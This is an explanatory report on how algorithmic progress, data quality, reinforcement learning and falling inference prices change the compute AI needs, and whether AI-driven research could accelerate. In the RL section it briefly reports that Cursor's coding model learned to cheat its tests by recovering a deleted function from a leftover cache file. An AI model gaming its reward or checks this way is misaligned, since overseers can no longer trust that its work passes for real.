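|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Mixture of experts and all smaller changes | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two rows make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Better data, which this total leaves out, could account for part of the difference.

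This is a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. Even with the losses at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485 if the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller, and rise to 35,860 if it were a quarter larger. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and almost no time learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and transformers probably gain more than LSTMs from long passages.

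One older measurement supports the first part of the extrapolation. Extended only to the compute of 2017, the fitted lines give a saving of 77 times. Hernandez and Brown found that the transformer of that year matched a 2014 recurrent network at translation with 61 times less compute. But they found a saving of only 9 times when they compared it with Google's 2016 recurrent translation system. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the transformer saved 7.2 times, with a range of 3.3 to 45.7. Their fit assumes that switching to a transformer lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so it could not have shown a saving that grows as steeply as the extrapolated one.

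### What released models show

Another approach is to compare the models that companies have released. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The paper relates each score to the model's training compute, release period and developer, and attributes the remaining variation to the individual model. Ten times the compute raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.2, enough to take a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

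Methods that spread through the whole field cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last of three release periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 20 months apart, so the yearly factor was roughly 3.5. The differences between developers were larger. A typical small developer would have needed 61 times as much compute to match Microsoft's results, and 2.3 times as much to match DeepSeek's. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, the most efficient tenth used compute at least 41 times as efficiently as the least efficient tenth.

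Yet compute explains most of the progress among the best models. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and report that compute grew almost 5,000-fold. That figure is probably too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so a 5,000-fold increase would mean that GPT-4.5 used eight times the compute estimated for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute grew at most about 600-fold. It would still account for about three-quarters of the progress on a logarithmic scale, and shared methods would account for the rest.

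Better methods saved much more compute at lower levels of performance. The compute needed for a score of 15 per cent, after correcting for guesses, fell by a factor of 50 among the main developers and by a factor of about 8,000 when small developers are included. This seems to contradict the finding that better methods help large models most. Part of the explanation may be that small models learn from large ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model usually isn't counted. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. Microsoft's Phi models learned partly from text written by other models, whose training compute is also left out. These methods save compute for whoever trains the small model, but they depend on somebody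 having already trained a large one, so they can't improve the best models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found faster progress. Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so they combined 38 of them into a single scale of ability, using the scores of 179 models. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used Meta's three Llama families, in each of which models of several sizes share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. A lab could therefore reach the same ability with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times, less compute each year. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of those with the highest ability, the rate was 9 times a year.

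Dividing by k makes these rates very uncertain, because the less compute helps, the more of the progress the formula attributes to methods. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4 times a year, using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues also had too little data to test whether better methods had changed k, so they assumed that a year's progress reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale.

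### How much of the saving comes from data

None of these comparisons of released models can separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that the improvement came mostly from text. Model designs changed little between 2022 and 2024, while labs replaced raw web pages with filtered and generated text aimed at the tasks they cared about. He saw algorithms starting to contribute more in 2025, with new forms of attention and new rules for adjusting parameters.

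For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and replacing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. The product of these is 44, but making both changes cut compute by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. In this experiment too, the combined saving was smaller than the product of the separate savings.

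Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by stopping them from breaking down or running out of memory, and a comparison of small runs does not measure that benefit. They also expect better text to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre pages as well as good ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an experiment in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The compute saved by filtering text may therefore shrink with scale, while the compute saved by transformers grows.

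### Why the estimates differ

A further measurement uses a fixed and fairly modest target. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Put on a yearly basis, the estimates look like this:

| Source | Result held fixed | Saving per year |
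|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.6 times |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | 2.8 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 3.5 times |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Ability on 38 benchmarks | 6 times |

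Some of the estimates are close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the halving time of eight months with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about a fourfold gain a year, and with an estimate of about a threefold gain a year derived from falling prices for using models.

The choice of baseline alone can produce almost any rate of improvement. If a lab trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its methods, its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, because the gap between the two designs widens with compute. Its gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

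Scale matters for the same reason. Using figures from an earlier version of the LSTM comparison, Forethought estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 21,400 between 2017 and 2025 for labs whose compute grew with the field. For a lab that stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the factor was 155, and almost all of that came from switching to transformers. The saving from mixture of experts may also grow with compute, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of two. Forethought cites one estimate of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another of 20 times at 10^20. The two estimates differ widely, but in both the saving increases with compute.

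The estimate also depends on the benchmark. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods had saved a factor of 11 instead of 7.5. Developers can choose training text to suit a popular test, which raises the score more than it raises the model's usefulness.

The hardest problem in measuring these savings is that compute and methods improved together. A model from 2023 differs from one from 2017 in both, and very few people have trained old designs with modern amounts of compute. Small experiments avoid this problem, but their results have to be extrapolated to larger models. Comparisons of released models cover the right scale but can't hold everything else fixed. Both approaches also rely on published methods or outside estimates of compute, and Cunningham and colleagues count the rate of progress inside the labs among the biggest unknowns. Epoch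 AI's best guess for the savings across all training, including the stages after pretraining, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

### Whether better methods can replace compute

If most of the saving appears only in larger runs, better methods can't simply replace growth in compute when it stops. Under the relation above, fivefold annual growth in compute raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by a factor of about 1.9 a year (5^0.39), even without new methods. If compute grew only as fast as price-performance, about 1.5 times a year, that factor would fall to 1.2. With constant compute, the advantage would stay the same, and any further saving would have to come from new methods.

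This part of the saving also doesn't help a lab that already uses transformers. The widening gap is the difference between the transformer's scaling law and the LSTM's, and a forecast based on the transformer's law already includes it. Adding the full historical rate of algorithmic progress to a forecast from the Chinchilla formula therefore counts the same improvement twice.

Dependence on scale also makes good methods harder to recognise. At 10^15 FLOP the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than ten, which a researcher could have mistaken for the effect of better tuning. A method might even do worse than its rivals in small tests but better in large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, describing the opposite problem, that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A lab without growing compute would therefore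 have trouble finding and using the methods that matter most.

However, the past may be a poor guide to what researchers would do with constant compute. While training budgets grew several-fold a year, researchers had strong reason to look for methods that would help in the next, larger run, and little reason to pursue ones that helped only at the current size. This may partly explain why so many of the methods they found depend on scale. If budgets stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that help at the current size.

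There is some evidence that researchers would keep finding savings even if training runs stopped growing. The designers of MobileNet and ShuffleNet wanted networks that could run on phones, and within six years of AlexNet they had cut the compute needed to match it by a factor of 25. The 700-fold saving on GPT-2 was also for reaching a fixed loss, and it is far larger than the experiments with LSTMs and small transformers would suggest. But it is a saving in training time, so it may include faster kernels and lower precision as well as better learning. Researchers may also have found some of these methods in large runs and then applied them to small ones, which they couldn't do without larger runs to learn from.

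Forethought concludes that if each level of compute makes a different set of methods useful, the past rate of discovery is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at today's level. There could be more or fewer than before. More compute also makes such methods easier to spot. If nobody had invented the transformer until 2026, even a clumsy version would have beaten an LSTM by a factor of perhaps a hundred, and somebody would soon have noticed.

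The measurements at small, fixed targets are probably the best guide for a lab whose training runs stop growing. They range from 1.6 times a year in Patel and Han's experiments to 2.5 times a year for reaching GPT-2's loss. At those rates, a hundredfold gain would take five to ten years. Even those rates come from a period when the field's total compute was growing every year, which let researchers run more experiments.

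## Gains from reinforcement learning and from longer thinking

Since 2024, labs have had a second large source of improvement besides pretraining. They use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, and they let the trained models write much longer reasoning before answering.

### How a model learns to reason

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure for mathematics. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Each attempt consists of reasoning and a final answer, and the attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program then checks every final answer against the known solution.

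Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each right attempt a score of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The software then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, and moves on to the next batch.

The program doesn't check the reasoning, but attempts that split the problem into steps, or go back after a mistake, reach the right answer more often. Training therefore makes these habits more common, and the reasoning tends to grow longer. Longer reasoning helps because a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, about two FLOP per parameter. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering does 10,000 times as much arithmetic as one that answers in a single token, and it can read its own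 intermediate results. Khatri and colleagues had to cap the reasoning at 12,288 tokens, because uncontrolled growth in length made training slow and unstable. When a model reached the cap, the software inserted a sentence saying that time was up.

The same method works for longer tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has an agent delete a feature from a working software project and then trains its model to write the feature again. The project's tests supply the reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single score at the end gives little information about which tokens caused a failure. The model also learned to cheat, in one case by recovering part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file.

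### Better answers and longer answers

Reinforcement learning improves the answers a model gives at a fixed length and also lets it make good use of more length. The lab pays for the training once, but the extra length costs money every time the model answers.

Toby Ord separated the gain from reinforcement learning from the gain from longer thinking by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the base model it was probably built from. When their answers were the same length, the reasoning model did only slightly better. Most of its lead came from giving answers about 30 times as long. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1 per cent to the training cost of the first reasoning models, so almost all of their extra cost came from running them.

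OpenAI's o1, the first model sold as a reasoning model, did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes this to the new training stage, since o1 didn't use much more training compute. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that reasoning improved results on three such benchmarks about as much as using ten times the training compute would. That estimate includes the effect of longer thinking as well as the new training, because the reasoning models also wrote longer answers.

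### Whether this was another one-time jump

Reinforcement learning could grow very quickly because it started small. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75 per cent of the compute used for pretraining. The share was below 1 per cent for one of Nvidia's reasoning models and below 0.01 per cent for one of Microsoft's, though both companies also trained these models on reasoning generated by other models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, which it had released only months earlier.

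In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* explained why this pace could not last. Suppose the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months. After eight months it has grown a hundredfold and equals pretraining compute, while total training compute has only doubled. The next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute, which is four or five times a year instead of a thousand.

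Some developers have already reached that point. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for Composer 1.5, released in February 2026. The company says in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that the training after pretraining took more compute than pretraining. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published how they divided compute between pretraining and later training in 2026.

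Other evidence about them is indirect. Scale AI, which prepares training material for several large labs, said that reinforcement learning had grown from under a quarter of its training work to more than half in about six months (Kantrowitz 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Reinforcement learning's share of the labs' compute may differ a good deal from its share of Scale AI's work. In November 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert) compared the cost of all the training stages after pretraining with the cost of pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers.

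Reinforcement learning also tends to take more chip time than pretraining for the same amount of compute, because most of the work is generating attempts, which uses chips inefficiently. In a March 2026 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning reaches 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's peak speed and pretraining 15 to 35 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time per FLOP, so a lab that divides its FLOP equally between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip time on reinforcement learning. Better software could recover some of that time.

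So the rapid growth in reinforcement learning's share was a one-time gain, and at some developers it is over. It is less clear whether the resulting progress was too. In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist examined Epoch AI's index of model ability in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. On that index, OpenAI's best models began to improve about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Each lab sped up once and then kept a roughly steady pace.

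If the speed-up had come only from the rising share of reinforcement learning, OpenAI's progress should have slowed once that share could no longer rise quickly. With the share growing tenfold every few months, the slowdown would have come within about a year. But progress has followed a roughly straight line for two years, so either the share rose more slowly than that or something else took over, such as better methods or more tasks. The data are sparse, and we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

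The progress also doesn't seem to have required record amounts of compute. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The statement doesn't cover every model, and the largest may well be an exception.

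### The ceiling in the fitted curves

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest published study of how performance grows with reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 of the problems for testing and went over the rest repeatedly. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of test problems that the model solved:

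R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

B was about 2 for their best recipe. At that value, the model has made 20 per cent of the gain at half of M, 80 per cent at twice M and 94 per cent at four times M. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes only four times the compute, but even a hundredfold increase after that can add no more than the remaining 20 per cent. The power laws for pretraining do not level off so abruptly.

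The ceiling for the best recipe was 61 per cent, give or take 2 points. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the score up to 100,000.

However, this ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent in an early version of the recipe. Increasing the length limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Other changes, such as having chips generate new attempts without waiting for the next update, mostly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner.

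A lab can also add harder problems, which Khatri and colleagues did not do. Cursor's model began to solve most of its training problems partway through a run, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many generated tasks as it used for the previous version.

Better pretraining also helps. Cursor found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning, as Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2*. In the experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the best model size for reinforcement learning grows as a power of the compute. A lab that puts all its extra compute into reinforcement learning and keeps the same base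 model will therefore reach a limit that a better base model would have raised.

Nobody outside the labs knows how close today's models are to their ceilings. The S-curve flattens only late in very long runs, so shorter runs can't locate the ceiling reliably. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also tests a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both laws fit the data closely, but their forecasts were reliable only up to about twice the compute used to fit them, and were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Neither law can therefore reliably predict the effect of another hundredfold increase.

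### Whether the returns are poor

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales badly and that most of its benefit comes from making longer answers useful. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for school students. One plots the score against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute o1 used to answer. In each chart, compute varies by a factor of about 100.

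| | Score at the start | Score after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| More compute per answer | 20% | 80% |
| More reinforcement learning | 33% | 66% |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves results about half as much as a tenfold increase in answer length, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning helps about as much as making answers three times as long, and Ord found roughly the same ratio when he compared o1 with o3.

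Ord then extended the argument to whole generations of models. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Other estimates suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves a model about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in compute per answer. By Ord's ratio, reinforcement learning would need a millionfold increase in compute to match that, which no lab could afford. He considers this a rough guess.

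Returns are this poor partly because the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining, the text gives the right answer for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write 100,000 tokens and receive only a pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information.

Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). He agrees that longer answers are often a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, and that the new tasks reinforcement learning makes possible usually need long answers. But he finds the figure of 10,000 hard to rely on, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points.

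Methods have probably also improved since then. Denain notes that the curve for Khatri and colleagues' best recipe rose more than twice as steeply as the curve for a common older one. Doubling the slope would be enough to close the gap between the table's two rows. But the comparison of recipes comes from much smaller runs than OpenAI's, and a steeper curve also reaches its ceiling sooner.

Even at Ord's exchange rate, more reinforcement learning can be worth the cost for a popular model. Suppose a lab has spent $250 million on reinforcement learning and pays $5 billion a year to answer users. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold would cost another $2.25 billion once, while getting the same improvement by making every answer three times as long would cost another $10 billion a year. A second tenfold increase would cost $22.5 billion, so it would pay off only if the model stayed in use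 for more than two years.

It is also unclear how widely the gains apply. Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on training environments, told Kantrowitz that some skill carries over to tasks a model hasn't practised, but that there are "fundamental limitations". If Rane is right, labs have to pay for separate tasks and training in many fields.

### How fast a given result gets cheaper

Denain also objects that the cost of longer answers falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year. Denain estimates that the cost generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year.

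In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) reach the same range with more data. They multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, because a model with a lower price per token can still cost more if it writes more tokens. Estimates based only on the price per token had found falls of up to a thousandfold a year.

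They then compared models that offered the best value when they came out, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell. To split the fall into its causes, they looked separately at models whose weights anyone can download. Many companies can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fell faster when the sample included closed models, they attributed the difference to shrinking profit margins. They also removed the effect of hardware, which they took to get 30 per cent cheaper a year for the same performance. They attributed the rest to better algorithms:

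| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

"Algorithms" here covers everything left over, including better training data and small models that imitate large ones. The totals are also uncertain, with 90 per cent confidence intervals of 2.4 to 11.5 for the science questions and 5.3 to 26 for mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, is 4.7, but it is based on 13 data points and its interval includes the possibility that prices rose. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On the science questions, they fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group and 1.7 in the bottom group.

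Take a task that costs $1,000 in compute today:

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.43 times (hardware alone) | $700 | $490 | $343 |
| 5 times | $200 | $40 | $8 |
| 10 times | $100 | $10 | $1 |

If a person does the same task for $100, the AI matches that price after one year in the bottom row and about 17 months in the middle row. With better hardware alone, it would take six and a half years.

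Assuming that these rates will last three years is a bold extrapolation from 19 months of data. Competition can lower prices only until profit margins are gone, and the chip shortage that Epoch AI reports is already pushing prices up. Denain adds that there is probably a size below which a model can't do general work as an agent, however well it is trained to imitate a larger one. Small models trained this way also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, so the measured fall in price may be overstated.

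### Why the best results still get more expensive

Over the same period, the cost of running the highest-scoring model on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that the two trends are compatible because one is in the price of a fixed score and the other is in the price of the best available score, which keeps rising.

Suppose the hardest task AI can do today costs $1,000. A year later, a new model can do a harder one that would take $30,000 of compute at today's prices. If prices have fallen fivefold, the harder task costs $6,000 and the old one $200. The most anyone pays for a single task has risen sixfold, while every task that was possible before has become cheaper. If prices fall fivefold again the next year, the harder task will cost $1,200.

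Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from higher spending. When Gundlach and colleagues held the price constant, the best-value models' scores improved about half as fast on the science questions, but only about 15 per cent more slowly in mathematics.

Ord asks whether the cost of AI agents is growing faster than their time horizons. If it is, the longest horizons show what AI can do regardless of price, which he calls "the Formula 1 of AI performance". But longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* recommends measuring AI's cost as a share of the human cost. If a task takes twice as much work and costs twice as much for both AI and humans, AI is as competitive as it was on the shorter task.

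METR's data so far favour this more optimistic reading. When models have succeeded at tasks near their 50 per cent horizon, the compute has cost roughly 3 per cent of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as horizons have grown. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, so the true share could be higher. At 3 per cent, users could spend about 33 times as much per task before AI cost as much as a person. They could make that increase only once, although falling prices would allow further increases.

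How much such spending would achieve depends on whether models can use it. Early reasoning models gained little from thinking for much longer than they had in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving well beyond that point, and that labs are still learning how to extend the range, for example by having many copies of a model work together.

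## Whether researchers can keep finding software gains

New training methods, faster kernels and reasoning that uses less compute all come from research. How long these improvements continue depends on how much research each further one takes and whether labs can do that much.

### Why steady progress takes growing effort

In most industries, each improvement takes more research than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the pace of improvement in several fields with the number of people working on it. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density, by increasing their research effort, and each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

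Cunningham and colleagues apply a standard economic model of this pattern to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed for a given result halves, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, growth slows as A rises. For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which gives

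growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ ÷ β is the return to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and efficiency is now tripling yearly. The time to the next gains then depends on what happens to effort:

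| Yearly growth in research effort | Years to a tenfold gain | Years to a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 2 times | 2.7 | 6 |
| 1.25 times | 4.7 | 14 |
| None | 8.2 | 90 |

In the last row, researchers keep finding improvements, but efficiency rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. The return is uncertain. Tadepalli collects estimates that include 0.83 for chess programs, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Of these, only the estimate for language models has a range that excludes 1.

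Labs have so far increased their research effort about as fast as the first row requires. OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since ChatGPT came out, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Salaries have made up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff count for the same share of research effort and compute for the rest, effort has grown 2.9-fold a year.

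Labs can't keep hiring at this rate for long. A lab with 5,000 people that tripled its staff every year would employ 1.2 million after five years. Growth in compute will also slow when labs can no longer raise their spending so quickly. If hiring stopped and spending stayed flat, but chips gave 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, effort would still grow by about 25 per cent a year (third row of the table).

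The model treats progress as smooth. That assumption is safest if progress consists of many small discoveries, and Genewein and colleagues believe it mostly does. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest instead that two large changes produced most of the gain up to 2023. If so, the field could go years without a comparable discovery even while effort keeps growing.

### The compute that experiments need

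Most of a lab's research compute goes on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on final training runs. Researchers can rarely predict from theory whether a new method will work, so they train models with and without it, often at several sizes. Slower hardware growth would therefore also slow the discovery of new methods.

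How much it would slow discovery depends on whether more or better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with this formula:

speed of progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, with both set to 1 today. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, but the compute term stays put, so progress can never exceed a ceiling. With compute fixed, the formula gives these speeds relative to today's:

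| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI used the second row to argue that AI research can't accelerate far without more hardware. The value of −0.4 comes from a study of how easily American manufacturers replace machines with workers. Epoch AI wrote that at that value, the acceleration would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold.

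Tom Davidson disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Studies like the one on manufacturing typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while AI could multiply research labour by many thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as the best one. Over longer periods, companies reorganise their work around whatever they have plenty of, which brings ρ closer to zero.

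Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that compute is only a means to run them. When methods become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on the same chips with models of the same ability. There is good evidence against the objection that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count. The largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, so the world can run fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet progress in methods didn't slow down. But labs had far more compute for experiments at the end of those ten years than at the start, so this evidence doesn't show what happens when the total stops growing.

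The formula also assumes that all progress has to pass through the same bottleneck. Davidson thinks labs could get around it in several ways, such as learning from smaller experiments, stopping failed ones early or improving the software around a model, and that only one of these has to work. He finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which would rule out values of ρ below about −0.3. This rests on his judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, so people who think the speedup would be smaller have no reason to change their minds.

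His own guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year, without new hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

Epoch AI's conclusion depends on AI research resembling manufacturing and on the formula holding far outside the range where anyone has tested it. Davidson's depends on small experiments being a reliable guide to large training runs. The history of the transformer is mixed evidence for this. Its biggest savings came only at large scale, but measurements at several small sizes would have shown its advantage growing with size. Nobody has managed to measure ρ for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu tried, using changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but their estimates range from no substitution between the two to easy substitution.

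### When AI does the research

AI can add research labour without hiring. Better methods make AI more capable and reduce the compute needed to run it, which adds research effort and leads to more methods. For progress to keep accelerating with fixed staff and compute, each doubling of efficiency has to add more than enough research effort to produce the next doubling.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how far labs are from that point, using Epoch AI's index of model ability. Doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort for labs to reach that point, so each point has to add roughly 15 per cent.

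Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Even if they are right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, each point raised productivity by an average of only 9 per cent, compounded. Recent points have probably added more than earlier ones.

The threshold could also be higher than 15 per cent. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort has recently grown much faster than efficiency, the return to research is below 1 and each point has to add more. Part of this growth in effort is a one-time gain, because a share that has passed 1 per cent can't grow 100-fold again.

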